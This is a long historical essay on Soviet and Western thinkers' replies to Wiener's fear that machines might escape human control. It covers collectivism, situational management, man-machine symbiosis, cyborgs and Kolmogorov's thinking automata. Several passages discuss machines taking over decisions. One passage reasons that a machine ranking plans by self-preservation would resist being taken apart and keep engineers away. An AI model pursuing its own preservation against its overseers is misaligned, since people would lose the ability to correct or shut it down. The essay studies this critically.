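Kol'man replied that Wiener was not a Marxist and so did not understand that capitalism alone, by exploiting and dehumanizing people, creates the danger of a revolt against automation. In a communist society, he wrote, people will consciously accept collective discipline, and "the will of the collective" will become their own. In the preface, he had similarly described Wiener as a typical bourgeois intellectual who makes a career alone, fears the discipline of the working class, and cannot see that workers accept it freely.

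This reply has some merit, because people often resent orders from an owner who profits from their obedience, and may follow the same orders willingly when they have helped to decide on them. But Wiener's technicians objected to following a will that was not theirs, rather than to being exploited. A collective's decision can also feel like someone else's will to a person who lost the vote or never had one. Kol'man's argument therefore works only if the members of a communist society take a real part in forming the collective's will, or are at least free to disagree with it.

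Kol'man had accepted a similar standard himself. In the preface he agreed with Wiener that a society is doomed if its members hold their beliefs on orders from outside, because it will be unable to develop a healthy science. He had been sent to a labour camp for straying from the Party line on Marxism. In 1976, while living in Sweden, he resigned from the Soviet Communist Party in an open letter to its leader, Leonid Brezhnev. In a late memoir, *We Should Not Have Lived That Way*, which Peters quotes, he wrote that he had been sincerely "nourished by illusions which later deceived me". The memoir makes it hard to treat the Soviet Union as an example of the society he had in mind, though it does not prove that his 1968 argument was wrong.

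Wiener's disobedient technicians might also be useful. Dorodnitsyn's trust in the staff of large institutes makes sense only if the staff can refuse an order. Technicians who had fully adopted the will of the collective would be less likely to object when it made a mistake.

### Who owned the golem?

The rabbi in the legend owned the golem and used it to fetch water for his household. The water rose because he left it running, not because he was trying to dismiss anyone or win a war. It would have risen just as fast if the whole street had owned the golem.

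Kol'man's reply therefore works best against harm done by machines that do what their users want, as when a factory owner replaces workers or a general aims missiles, because a different social order might change what those users want. It is much weaker when a machine does something its user does not want. Kol'man could have covered that case by arguing that competition makes capitalists switch machines on before they understand them, whereas planners can wait. This would have been a better argument, but Soviet planners were themselves in a hurry to overtake the West.

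Kol'man treated another of Wiener's fables in the same way. In his preface, he wrote that Wiener compared the United States to an evil genie and to a machine that is unable to learn. Wiener's book did criticize American pride in technical know-how, but it also warned about machines that make decisions. A machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, and one that can learn, like the genie, need not make the decisions that people would have made or would accept. The warning applies to anyone who hands decisions to such a machine, including a socialist planner, but Kol'man's readers would not have learned this from the preface.

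### Whether Wiener blamed science

Kol'man also argued in 1968 that Wiener's guilt was misplaced. He compared Wiener to Einstein, who felt responsible for opening the way to nuclear weapons. Kol'man wrote that Wiener tormented himself with the thought that his child, cybernetics, might help to destroy humanity, and never fully understood that the social structure was to blame rather than science.

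As evidence, Kol'man cited a small book that Wiener published in 1964. Its title is given as "Man and God" in the US Army translation, but it is apparently *God and Golem, Inc.*, in whose preface Wiener wrote that unemployment caused by automation was no longer a matter of conjecture. Kol'man added that Wiener had spoken to him about these worries in the autumn of 1964, at a congress on cybernetic medicine in Naples. This cannot be right, because Wiener died in March of that year. Kol'man may have misremembered the date, or a printer or translator may have introduced the mistake.

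The charge is not very fair, because Wiener did blame society. In a passage of *Cybernetics* that Peters quotes, he wrote that the new science was contributing to the concentration of power, and that power always ends up "in the hands of the most unscrupulous". In 1955, the Soviet defenders of cybernetics had used such remarks to present him as a critic of capitalism. By 1968, Kol'man was complaining that Wiener had not been critical enough.

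Kol'man and Wiener disagreed about what was wrong with society. Kol'man blamed private ownership, a problem that common ownership might solve. But Wiener thought the problem was concentrated power, and if he was right, a state that owns every factory and every computer could be more dangerous than any company. Kol'man did not answer this. In his reply to Wiener, he assumed that once capitalists were gone, the people in charge would want what everybody else wanted.

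Kol'man's diagnosis also doesn't clear scientists of guilt. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter in which Wiener refused to share his wartime work with a company that was developing guided missiles. Triclot notes in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* that the letter appeared under the title "A Scientist Rebels". If Kol'man was right that capitalism turns discoveries into weapons, a scientist living under capitalism had even more reason to refuse.

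### A society that corrects itself

Kol'man also had a positive proposal. In the 1968 article he wrote that cybernetics should help people to govern society scientifically, and he described what a cybernetic model of such a society would look like:

- No part of the system is idle or overloaded.
- Negative feedback removes the deviations from equilibrium that inevitably appear as society develops.
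- The parts do not follow a rigid program, but allow for chance events and for local and temporary conditions.
- Information flows equally well from the "brain" to the "peripheral organs" and back again, with as little distortion as possible.
- The system's "memory" is as large and varied as possible.

He expected such a society to give all its members the greatest possible use of goods at the lowest possible cost.

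Negative feedback here means the same thing as in the steam engine. Suppose the shops in one town run out of winter boots. They report the shortage to the centre, which compares the report with its plan and sends more boots or tells a factory to make them. The correction shrinks as the shortage does. If the shops report late, or a factory manager hides spare capacity, the centre makes the wrong correction. Kol'man evidently understood this, since he asked for minimal distortion in both directions, but he didn't say how to achieve it.

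In 1953 Materialist ridiculed an American admiral for suggesting that mechanical brains might one day help to analyse international relations. In 1958 Kol'man was still cautious about using machines in government. Wiener's book discusses a Dominican friar, Dubarle, who imagined a machine that would collect statistics and take over the work of government. In his preface that year, Kol'man agreed with Wiener that such a machine was impossible because human behaviour is too complicated. He also repeated Wiener's warning that, if it were possible, it would be extremely dangerous because a group could use it to enrich itself and dominate others. He insisted only that machines could still help with planning. By 1968 he was recommending a cybernetic model of a whole society.

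The two positions are compatible if the model only advises the people who make the decisions. But the danger Kol'man conceded in 1958 remains. Somebody has to act as the "brain", and whoever does decides what counts as equilibrium and which differences from it are errors. If the townspeople would rather have books than boots, a report that boots are in stock will still look like success.

Kol'man pointed towards an answer when he wrote that the model would be a mere intellectual toy unless it followed the principles of Marx's *The Civil War in France* and Lenin's *The State and Revolution*. Marx's book praises the Paris Commune of 1871, whose officials earned workers' wages and could be dismissed by voters at short notice, and Lenin took up both ideas. Voters who can dismiss the "brain" can correct its goals as well as its mistakes. However, Kol'man did not include dismissal among the conditions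 for his model. Its "peripheral organs" can send information to the centre, such as reports of shortages, but this does not give them the power to replace the officials responsible.

Some Americans feared a cybernetic Soviet economy. Peters quotes a reviewer who wrote in 1963 that a much more efficient Soviet economy would be a major threat to the West, and that cybernetics might be one of the weapons Khrushchev had in mind when he threatened to "bury" it. John J. Ford, a Russian specialist at the CIA, wrote several alarming reports on the subject. He was discussing it with President Kennedy's senior advisers one evening in 1962 when news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba. After the crisis, the administration reviewed Soviet cybernetics and decided it was not an urgent threat.

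## The reply that people and machines will work as one

The self-correcting planned economy that Kol'man hoped for would need an enormous amount of arithmetic. In a mid-1970s interview reported in *Glushkov and His Ideas* (Pikhorovich, 2022), Glushkov estimated that managing the Soviet economy had required about 10^14 mathematical operations a year in the 1930s and now required about 10^16. If a person without a machine can do a million operations a year, this work would have taken 100 million people in the 1930s and ten billion in the 1970s, more than twice the world's population at the time.

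People who depend on machines this heavily have a reason to think of them as partners rather than enemies. "Working as one" could mean that a person and a computer divide a job, each doing the parts it does better, or that engineers connect a human brain directly to a machine. If people and computers only share the work, somebody must still make the final decision. Fiałkowski favoured a physical union partly because it might leave no separate party to disagree with.

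### The computer as an aid to creativity

According to Pikhorovich, Glushkov thought that a computer strengthens the brain as a hammer strengthens the hand or a microscope the eye, and so does not compete with people. This is true for those who keep their jobs and use the computer, but it can still replace some of their colleagues. In 1967 a television factory in Lviv started using the first automated management system in the Soviet Union. Production rose by 7 per cent, stocks fell by 20 per cent, and the factory needed considerably fewer engineers and administrators.

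Kirtchik (2023), in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, found that Soviet authors often distinguished creative acts from mechanical ones such as calculation. They believed that a computer could only reproduce existing patterns, so it should do the mechanical work and leave people to produce new ideas. Andrei Ershov, a leading computer scientist, promoted the algorithm as a way to amplify human creativity. Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general who led the Academy's work on AI, could therefore campaign for the field while denying that machines had any intellect of their own.

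A computer is easier to work with if it approaches a problem the way its user does. Mikhail Botvinnik, a chess grandmaster and electrical engineer, spent decades on a program modelled on how a chess master thinks, an approach the Academy's AI researchers favoured. They did not count Kaissa, a rival Moscow program, as AI because it worked through combinations of moves without imitating a human player. But Kaissa became the world computer chess champion, and Botvinnik never produced a program that could compete. A machine that reasons like its user may be the better partner and still lose, so an organization that badly wants to win may choose a different machine.

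### Situational management

Dmitry Pospelov, who shared Germogen's surname, ran a laboratory at the Academy's computing centre and became the intellectual leader of Soviet AI. From the mid-1960s he developed "situational management", a way of using computers to help run systems too complicated to describe with equations, such as a seaport, a city or an ecosystem. The Russian word for "management" here, *upravlenie*, can equally well be translated as "control".

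Glushkov's railway program had a clear quantity to minimize, the total cost of the line. Pospelov thought nobody could supply such a quantity for a city, because nobody can write its purpose as a formula. Cities also differ from one another, and some of a city's parts are people, who have free will and may not do what a planner expects. The people who run a city rely on rules of thumb that are approximate, change with circumstances and sometimes contradict each other.

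Pospelov wanted the machine to have this knowledge even though it would not fit into equations. He proposed storing it in a "semiotic model", which describes a situation partly in words and includes the roles people play and how events usually unfold. A distance in the model might be "very far", "quite far", "neither far nor close" or "very close", and he worked out special logics for reasoning with such terms. He relied heavily on the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin's studies of railway dispatchers.

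In their 1972 book *Thinking and Automata*, Pushkin and Pospelov criticized the General Problem Solver, an American program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The program treated every problem as a maze and chose the best available turning at each step. Pushkin and Pospelov pointed out that most problems do not come with the options already given. They wanted a machine that would model its surroundings and work out the options for itself.

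Suppose a storm closes half a port while a ship full of fruit waits outside and a power station runs short of coal. The model might record that the fruit will spoil soon, that the coal ship is quite close and that the dockers dislike working at night. The machine could then match this to a familiar kind of situation and suggest a few ways to handle it. But it has no formula for the port's purpose, so the manager has to decide whether the fruit or the coal matters more that day.

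This reply is better than saying only that people set a machine's goals. A machine without a formula for the port's purpose cannot follow a wrong one, and the manager can change priorities when circumstances change. But the manager relies on the machine's model of the port. If the model leaves out the fishermen who use the harbour, the machine's suggestions will not take them into account, and a busy manager may not notice.

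Machines meant to help managers could also easily end up deciding for them. In 1987 Gury Marchuk, the president of the Academy, described AI as a new kind of "automatic decision making" that would be flexible and agree with common sense. People are least able to tell whether a machine is right when a situation is too complex for them, and Kirtchik concludes that, in Pospelov's conception, this is when an intelligent machine would eventually take control.

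Pospelov was also interested in systems with no manager. In 1984 he and Viktor Varshavsky published a popular book, *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*, about large systems whose parts coordinate through local contacts. This was an awkward idea in a centrally planned state. Such a system has no powerful "brain" of the kind that made Kol'man's model of society dangerous, but nobody in it can tell everybody to stop. Researchers tried situational management in some experiments in industry, administration and medical diagnosis, but Kirtchik judges that the Soviet programme was far more speculative than its American counterpart. It provides little evidence about whether managers would still have made the final decisions.

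### Licklider's interim

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already imagined a closer partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close union. The fig tree, for example, cannot reproduce without the one species of insect that pollinates it, and the insect's larva lives inside the tree and depends on it for food.

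Glushkov's hammer fits what Licklider called "mechanically extended man". The person holding a hammer supplies all the initiative, but Licklider wanted the computer to contribute to the thinking. He also described a less attractive arrangement. Engineers had set out to automate some large control systems completely, and the people who remained mainly did the jobs that the engineers had failed to automate. These people were there "more to help than to be helped". A port manager who handled only the cases that the model couldn't would be in the same position.

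Licklider kept track of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 to find out which work a computer should take over. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He took several hours to put the results into comparable form and a few seconds to see the answer. He was also embarrassed to notice how often he chose problems based on the amount of clerical work involved.

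Licklider admitted that one person's diary is weak evidence about how other people work, but it suggested a sensible division of labour. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and deal with very unlikely events. The computer would search, calculate, plot graphs and run simulations. It would also help people formulate problems that are too hard to state without a computer. This would give the computer some influence over what people decide to pursue. Licklider expected the two contributions to blend so thoroughly that they would often be difficult to separate, as when a computer suggests a course of action that its user already had a hunch about.

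Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years", but that in the distant future machines alone would do most of the thinking. A study group on the US Air Force's future needs had estimated that machines could not do much military problem-solving by themselves before 1980. Licklider thought this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred, but he expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in human history.

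The fig tree and its insect stay together because each needs the other. Once a computer can set problems and judge answers as well as its human partner, it no longer needs the partner, and Licklider did not explain who would choose the goals after that. Soviet authors who thought of the computer as a tool avoided this difficulty by denying that a machine could ever do the creative part of the work. They and Licklider would have divided the work much the same way in 1960, but they disagreed about how long that division could last.

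### No two sides to fight

Like Licklider, Fiałkowski expected machines to outgrow the role of assistant. His article "In the Symbiosis with the Robot", written for the collection that Berg and colleagues edited, puts aside whether machines can think and asks whether people could build a device as capable as the brain. He pointed out that the brain itself is such a device, and he saw nothing in its evolution that could not happen again. Engineers also have a working model to study, so they need not rely on trial and error. He still expected the job to take hundreds of years, but added that he might be a pessimist.

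Fiałkowski thought people would need these devices because the brain evolved for the conditions our ancestors lived in, and technology now changes much faster than the brain can evolve. Jet pilots already have to make decisions faster than the brain can, so an autopilot does part of their work. He mentioned the "information barrier", a term Glushkov also used, and wondered whether the next generation would also meet a "conceptual barrier". He presumably meant problems that people could not understand even if they had all the information.

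He did not expect the self-improving machines he had called "problem No. 1" to be as obedient as a lathe or as easy to control as a car. He was counting on people to notice the danger in time, but he made this much less reassuring by conceding that they might not want to admit it, and that machines would then make all the decisions, as Wiener had warned.

Fiałkowski's solution was to join the brain to the machine. He gave the example of a rocket steered by the severed head of a cat. The cat watches the target on a screen, and the nerves that used to move its muscles control the rocket's engines. He described the rocket in the present tense but named nobody who had built one. He also cited a forecast that similar systems would be used for space flights in the 1980s.

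A person connected in this way could think about huge amounts of data very quickly. Fiałkowski argued that the problem of conflict would also disappear, because it would be meaningless to ask whether the resulting device was a human being or an automaton.

The cat is a poor example because it does not control the rocket, even though no struggle between the two is possible. The cat doesn't know what a rocket is, and somebody else has chosen the target and is using the cat's ability to follow it. Joining a brain to a machine therefore does not by itself give the brain control over what the two do together.

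Fiałkowski also assumed too quickly that sharing one body would prevent conflict. A smoker who wants to quit but lights another cigarette has an internal conflict. The same could happen in a joined person if the machine half learned to pursue something the human half did not want. The machine half would be much faster and might prevail most of the time before the human half noticed any conflict. The union also would not protect people who refused it or could not afford it. They would face beings with far greater abilities, and knowing that these beings were partly human would not help them much.

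Fiałkowski estimated that simple links between brains and machines were less than twenty years away and that machines as capable as the brain were centuries away. On that schedule, people would have a long time to join with machines before they had to live with independent ones. If the independent machines came first, his solution might arrive too late.

### Replacing the body

The philosopher I. Akchurin defended physical union in the same collection, in an article on the cyborg, a being that is part organism and part machine. Akchurin began with the artificial hearts, kidneys and limbs that engineers and doctors had already built, and apparently thought that a brain in an artificial body could last for thousands of years. Akchurin admitted that almost everybody opposes the idea when they first hear it, from something like emotional shock.

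Akchurin compared this reaction to medieval bans on dissection, and to John Calvin sending Michael Servetus, an early student of blood circulation, to the stake. The comparison with Servetus is misleading, because Geneva burned him for his views on the Trinity and infant baptism. Akchurin argued more convincingly that a person who takes a tablet for a headache is already interfering with the brain to some extent, with long-term effects that may be hard to predict, and that banning artificial organs would condemn many patients to death.

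These arguments make a strong case for artificial hearts but a weaker one for Fiałkowski's link, because a patient with a new heart can want the same things as before, while a machine connected to the brain might change what the patient wants. Akchurin saw that there might be a limit, and opened the article by asking where the area begins in which nobody, including humanity as a whole, has the right to intrude, even with the kindest intentions. Kol'man had expected the will of the collective to become each person's own, but Akchurin's question allows for a part of the person that no collective may alter. Akchurin left it to scientists and philosophers to find out where that part begins.

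### Who would "we" be?

Fiałkowski wrote that, if the union happened, "a new man and a new humanity" would arise with little in common with us. This comes close to admitting that he had changed the question. People who feared losing control wanted to know whether human beings like themselves would still decide their own future. In Fiałkowski's answer, beings called human decide the future, but those people might not recognize them as human. Using the word "humanity" for beings who might be largely machine doesn't make anyone safer, and neither does the statement by Berg and colleagues, in their preface, that living artificial organisms would hardly count as machines.

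There is a reasonable defence of Fiałkowski. People today differ greatly from their distant ancestors, and few regard this as a defeat for humanity. If people chose each step freely, could reverse it, and still cared about the same things afterwards, they might reasonably say they had survived the change. But Fiałkowski's article does not include these conditions. He wrote that the new humanity would understand its environment much better, but did not discuss what it would want.

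Later writers took the idea further. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Cybernetic Immortality* describes a person as a form of organization of matter, which might survive even a complete change of material. If this is right, a person could continue to exist after their mind had left the brain. Dubrovsky, in *Кибернетическое бессмертие* ("Cybernetic Immortality"), counts Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist who emigrated to the United States, as a supporter of this idea.

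Poddiakov (2013), in *Копируем ли разум* ("Are We Copying the Mind?"), objects that a mind exists only while it is working. A recorded mind would have to keep thinking, and would gradually become different from the original. The two might then disagree, for instance about who owns their house, and there would be two sides again.

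## The reply that a machine cannot want to rebel

Several Soviet writers thought an ordinary machine could never turn on people because it has never lived a life of its own. To rebel, it would have to want something for itself. They reasoned that only a person can do that, and that one becomes a person only by growing up among others. A recorded mind, by contrast, might quarrel with its original over a house because it would remember living there.

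This goes further than Kol'man's argument that designers supply a machine's purposes. On this view, even a machine that surprised its designers would have no reason to rebel, because nothing would matter to it. Psychology also supported the premise about society. Kirtchik reports that Lev Vygotsky's theory, which treats a child's development as essentially social, remained dominant among Soviet psychologists well into the 1960s and 1970s.

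### Gansovsky's four biographies

The science fiction writer Sever Gansovsky contributed an article, "The Machine as a Personality", to the collection that Berg and colleagues edited. He began by asking whether taking an intelligent robot apart might one day resemble murder, and thought it would only if the robot were a person. (The translation has "personality", presumably for *lichnost'*, which can mean either "person" or "personality".) He also asked whether machines might replace human civilization and drive people off the Earth, and answered, "We will not be ejected."

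Gansovsky's reason was that every person is the result of four biographies. The first is the history of the species, which gives a person a human body, and the second is that body's own growth. In the third, a child learns to speak and so comes into contact with a culture thousands of years old. The fourth is the person's own part in social life. Gansovsky thought people today are much alike in body and differ mainly in their social lives. He pictured each of them standing on a mountain made of everything that others have thought and done.

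Gansovsky wrote that a machine might one day equal the brain in capacity, but nobody could give it the last two biographies by loading it with books. Engineers could store *War and Peace* in a computer, which could then instantly supply the words that follow any line. It still wouldn't know the novel as a reader does, because Natasha Rostova matters only to readers who have had dreams like hers. He also imagined a robot that works beside a group of colleagues and stores every conversation in its memory. He thought it could share their experience only if it enjoyed fresh air, had a family and made friends, and that to do this it would have to resemble a human being inside and out.

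Computer programs can now discuss Natasha at length, so the ability to do more than recite the text no longer distinguishes people from machines. Gansovsky could reply that the programs have still never had dreams like hers. That may be true, but it is unclear why a machine would need such dreams to drive people off the Earth, since a flood can force everyone out of a town without having a biography.

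Gansovsky also discussed what machines were able to do. He conceded that they were already far ahead on many narrow problems if intelligence meant making suitable choices from the information received, as the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby had defined it. Gansovsky preferred to define it as the ability to connect things as different as an elementary particle, a stranger's face and Pushkin's poetry, and to judge them by the interests of society. By that standard, he thought, even the humblest person was more intelligent than the cleverest machine. But his definition doesn't change what machines can do, and Ashby's kind of intelligence might matter more in a struggle over land or electricity.

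Gansovsky also excluded from his subject people's relations with a biological robot that scientists had grown from the right genetic code and that was like a human being in every way. He wrote that other machines could not become persons without a stable, developed society of their own kind, which he called "quite hypothetical" for the present. His argument therefore does little to answer fears about machines that do form such a society.

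Two engineers in the same collection, Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky, set an even harder test. They would accept an artificial being as fully alive only if it could spend its whole life in human society, with equal rights, working and resting as others do. Yet they had no doubt that "thinking" automata would appear, and they expected these to think completely differently from people, just as aircraft do not fly like birds. If they were right, a machine might also pursue a goal in its own way, without having lived anything like a human life.

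### Dneprov's stadium

Anatoly Dneprov tried to show in his short story *The Game* (1961) that machines do not even think. Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich, a physicist who had served in military intelligence. In the story, a Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to play a "purely mathematical game" at Lenin Stadium.

Zarubin arranges the players in blocks on the grass and gives binary numbers to one of them, who passes each number right, left or back depending on its first digits. Most of the others add their own number to whatever they receive and pass on the result. The narrator instead keeps only the first four digits, so that 111010 becomes 1110. This goes on for hours in the heat, and a student from Saratov gets fed up and leaves early.

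The next day Zarubin asks who speaks Portuguese, and everybody laughs, because nobody does. He then tells them they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, which the English version of the story gives as "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator suspects the student from Saratov made the mistake. The players had been imitating a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgian delegation served as its memory, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar, and the Russians were the dictionary.

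Zarubin argues that if the players had no idea what they were doing, nobody can seriously talk about the thoughts of a device made of radio tubes and semiconductors. Kirtchik notes that this closely resembles the "Chinese room" argument, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but gives sensible answers in Chinese by following written rules.

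One delegate, Anton Golovin, objects that nobody thinks a single neuron has thoughts either, and that a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin asks whether "machine superthoughts" had been floating in the air above the stadium, and Golovin sits down. He gave up too easily, because if ignorant parts could never make up a whole that understands something, brains could not understand anything. Zarubin's joke shows that a thinking stadium is a strange idea, which does not make it false. Golovin's objection shows that the players' ignorance does not settle whether the stadium understood Portuguese.

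### A quarrel between people

Evald Ilyenkov (1924–79), an unorthodox Marxist philosopher, thought that the mind could not be found inside a single brain or machine. He held that experience and social activity form a person's body and mind (Jacobs 2025, *On the Soul*). He wrote that to see the world like a human is to see it "through the eyes of all other people" (quoted at the start of Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald*). In his parody "The Mystery of the Black Box", he argued that a computer's logic does not allow contradictions, whereas human thought develops through them.

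In a 1966 article with two colleagues, which Kirtchik quotes, Ilyenkov wrote that Western engineers and mathematicians were confused about the "man–machine" problem because they did not know how to formulate it. He thought it was really about "the relationship between man and man", with machines among the things through which people deal with one another. Suppose a worker on an assembly line feels that the conveyor belt is driving her too hard. The belt has no wants, so her conflict is with the manager who set its speed.

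This is a good way to find out who is responsible, and it works in socialist and capitalist factories alike. But like Kol'man's reply about capitalism, it helps little when nobody wanted what the machine did. If a mistake in its program speeds up the belt, addressing the worker's relationship with her manager will not correct the mistake.

Germogen Pospelov, who led the Academy's work on AI, reached a similar view. In 1985 he wrote that a computer can produce the same results as human creative work, but only because people have put their knowledge and intellect into it. He added that "the machine has no intellect of its own", so a chess tournament with a computer is really a tournament between programmers. The following year he told the Academy that artificial intelligence in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist", but he also urged the Academy to set up a council on the subject.

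Pospelov's chess example does little to support his argument. A programmer can lose to a program he wrote himself, and if only programmers are playing, it is hard to say who beat him. Pospelov may have been right about where the program's skill came from, but knowing this would not help the programmer beat it.

### "No aim, no needs, and no criteria"

Other Soviet authors thought that a machine could have an aim. Kolmogorov accepted in principle that people could build thinking beings. In *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics* (1961), Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in sketched how a machine might set its own goals. They were answering M. N. Andryushchenko, who had written that a machine has "no aim, no needs, and no criteria". Their criticism and his response had first appeared in a Moscow philosophical journal in 1960.

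They dealt with the philosophical charges first. Critics called the thinking machine an idealist notion, but the three men saw no idealism in it, since a machine is a material object. They pointed out that life had arisen from lifeless matter as matter became more complex, and asked why something like thought could not arise in a machine in the same way. They thought that insisting a mind needs a living body, because minds on Earth have one, was the sort of geocentrism that Engels had mocked.

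In their design, people give a machine a general algorithm, artificial sense organs and a memory that holds human knowledge. The machine uses these to work out several possible sets of instructions for itself, and picks the best set by a general criterion, such as preserving its own structure. The authors suggested that picking the instructions amounts to setting a goal and following them amounts to pursuing it.

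Andryushchenko replied that needs come only from metabolism. A living thing has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or it falls apart, whereas a computer lasts best when isolated from them. Andryushchenko imagined a solar-powered toy that moves into the sun to charge itself and into the shade when it is fully charged. In Andryushchenko's view, the toy only seems to have needs, because if somebody shuts it away it stays intact and works again once recharged. A toy that steers around an obstacle is not avoiding pain either, since its maker could equally well have made it hit the obstacle again and again.

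This is perhaps the best Soviet argument that nothing matters to a machine. But the machine that Borshchev and colleagues described would choose its instructions in the same way whether or not anything mattered to it. If it ranked plans by how well they preserved its structure, it would reject any plan in which engineers took it apart, and it might prefer one that kept the engineers away. It might let them switch it off because, as Andryushchenko observed, an idle computer keeps its structure. Borshchev and colleagues mentioned self-preservation only as an example of a criterion and did not discuss what it could mean for people.

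Andryushchenko also used a comparison from Marx. A bee builds its cells with the least possible wax, but even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he first builds the cell in his head. Andryushchenko concluded that good results do not prove that a bee or a machine thinks. This is right, but a machine that does not think could still do harm, just as a swarm of bees can kill without planning to.

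### Lem's surprises

In "Myths of Science", his contribution to the 1968 collection, Lem treats the revolt of the machines as a new version of an old myth about Satan. He thought people would certainly be able to build an exact electronic copy of a living brain one day, but that nobody would bother, just as atomic scientists can turn mercury into gold but don't. He believed that people who feared a revolt were imagining machines in their own image.

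Gansovsky claimed that a machine could never have a self, but Lem wrote that nobody knew whether machines would show signs of individuality once they passed a certain threshold of complexity. If they did, he wrote, their individuality would be as different from ours as a human body is from an atomic reactor. He told readers to prepare for "surprises, troubles and disturbances" that nobody could yet imagine. Gansovsky's four biographies would be little help in predicting what such a machine might do, because they describe only how someone becomes human.

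Lem had already imagined one such surprise in his 1964 novel *The Invincible*, which Vladimir Borisov describes in a chapter on Lem in the Russian science newspaper ТрВ-Наука (2023). Machines from an alien civilization end up alone on a planet and fight each other over energy. The more intelligent ones lose because they need too much of it. The only mobile survivors are tiny, insect-like devices, which gather into clouds when in danger. A scientist in the novel is sure the clouds have no mind or plan. When people arrive, the devices block their communications, as they had blocked those of earlier enemies.

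A novel cannot show that this is likely, but it shows that machines could overpower people without wanting anything. Lem also made fun of the opposite case in *The Futurological Congress* (1971), where a stupid machine does as it is told, while a clever one, which doesn't hate anyone either, first works out whether it would be easier to do the job or get out of it.

"Myths of Science" also warns that wishes can do harm by coming true. It suggests that people might learn to freeze themselves and travel millions of years into the future, but they would wake in an alien world and might find that their own culture had disappeared. Proving that a machine cannot want to rebel does not prevent this kind of harm, because the mistake is in what people ask for.

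The players in Dneprov's stadium had no way to tell a harmful order from a harmless one. Zarubin could have had them calculate a missile's path, and they would have passed the numbers along just as patiently. The student from Saratov left because she was bored and dizzy, and apparently spoiled one word. If Zarubin had told the players they were aiming a missile, many more of them might have walked out, but a real Ural computer would have kept calculating.

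## The reply that stronger machines are nothing to fear

Gansovsky and Andryushchenko took comfort in something they thought a machine would always lack, but Kolmogorov did not. In his 1961 lecture "Automata and Life", he argued that people could in principle build living beings that had emotions, a will and thoughts of their own, and that could reproduce and improve. He thought this prospect should please his listeners.

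In the translation of the lecture in the collection by Berg and colleagues, Kolmogorov joins the "extremely desperate" cyberneticists, who saw no limit in principle to what their methods could explain about life and consciousness. Tondl (1963), in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky*, a Czech survey of the dispute that followed, quotes a version with "extremely daring" instead. Kolmogorov surely meant "daring", since nothing else in the lecture sounds desperate.

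### No permanent advantage

Kolmogorov proposed judging whether something thinks by what it can do. In his letter to Berg, he gave the example of a material system with which one can sensibly discuss problems of modern science or literature. He wrote that anyone who accepts such a test has to accept that people can in principle create thinking beings. Computer programs can now hold discussions of this kind, so by Kolmogorov's test people have already created thinking beings.

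Kolmogorov also rejected a popular argument that people would always stay ahead of machines. Logicians had proved that any sufficiently rich formal system allows meaningful questions that nobody can answer within it. Some concluded that a machine would be unable to get past these questions, while a person could simply think of the answer. Kolmogorov replied that this argument treats a person as an infinitely complex organism containing an infinite number of truths. To fit that description, he joked, humanity would have to settle the stars, spread its calculations across infinite space and leave its descendants to continue them.

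Kolmogorov illustrated the real limits of machines with switches. Three switches have 2^3 = 8 settings. If a lamp can be on or off at each setting, there are 2^8 = 256 possible circuits, and a patient person can go through them all. With five switches there are 2^32, or more than four billion. A machine can go through more circuits than a person, but with seven switches there are more than 10^38, and no machine could try them one by one. Kolmogorov could imagine machines that outdid people, but he concluded that some finite problems would stay out of reach however far technology developed.

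If Kolmogorov was right about the switches, people can run into a problem that nobody will ever solve. That is hard to reconcile with the preface to the same book, where the editors quoted Marx's remark that mankind sets itself only problems it can solve. They used the remark to explain why nobody could yet say how to make a thinking being, but a reader might also have taken it as reassurance that if machines ever become hard to control, people will by then have the means to control them.

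He also suspected that imitating conscious thought might take far fewer parts than copying the whole brain. He pointed out that a slalom racer handles more information in ten seconds than a mathematician does in a longer period of hard thinking. The achievements people are proudest of might therefore be easier to reproduce than skiing.

None of this was close in 1961, and Kolmogorov made fun of people who thought it was. He described a machine that "composed" music from a store of about 70 songs. It took four notes from one song, found the other places where they occurred in the same order, chose one at random and copied the next note, then repeated the search with the latest four notes. If it matched seven notes at a time, it could only play an existing song to the end, because two songs almost never share seven notes in a row. With two, there were so many possible next notes that no melody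 came out. Kolmogorov thought designers were copying only the outward features of composition if they could not say how a being that wants music differs from one that doesn't.

He told Berg that his ideas were not at all new and that many people in the Soviet Union shared them. But Kirtchik finds that a different view eventually won, in which computers were tools to think with and did not think themselves.

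Even so, Kol'man gave some ground in his reply to Kolmogorov. He did not dispute that it was legitimate to assume that people might one day describe emotions and the will exactly, and that nothing in principle would then stop cybernetic devices from reproducing them. He asked only that everybody remember this was a hypothesis and far from reality. A reader who feared such machines could fairly have answered that Kol'man had not ruled them out.

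### The fear he called silly

Near the end of the lecture, Kolmogorov turned to what he called the ethical side of cybernetics. He thought people were hostile to cybernetics because they did not want to admit that a person is a material system of finite complexity, which somebody could simulate. They found the idea degrading, and were repelled and frightened by the thought of "encoding" a person and sending them somewhere by telegraph. Kolmogorov also mentioned a worry that exact analysis would give no reason to call one kind of music nobler than another.

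He answered that trying to understand ourselves completely is not degrading, and that only half-knowledge makes it seem so. He wanted people to replace their "silly and senseless fear" of being simulated by automata with satisfaction that human beings, who until recently had found simple arithmetic lofty and incomprehensible, might now create such complex and wonderful things. In the letter to Berg he added that no progress in understanding or modelling creative work could lessen its value and beauty, and he put both words in capitals.

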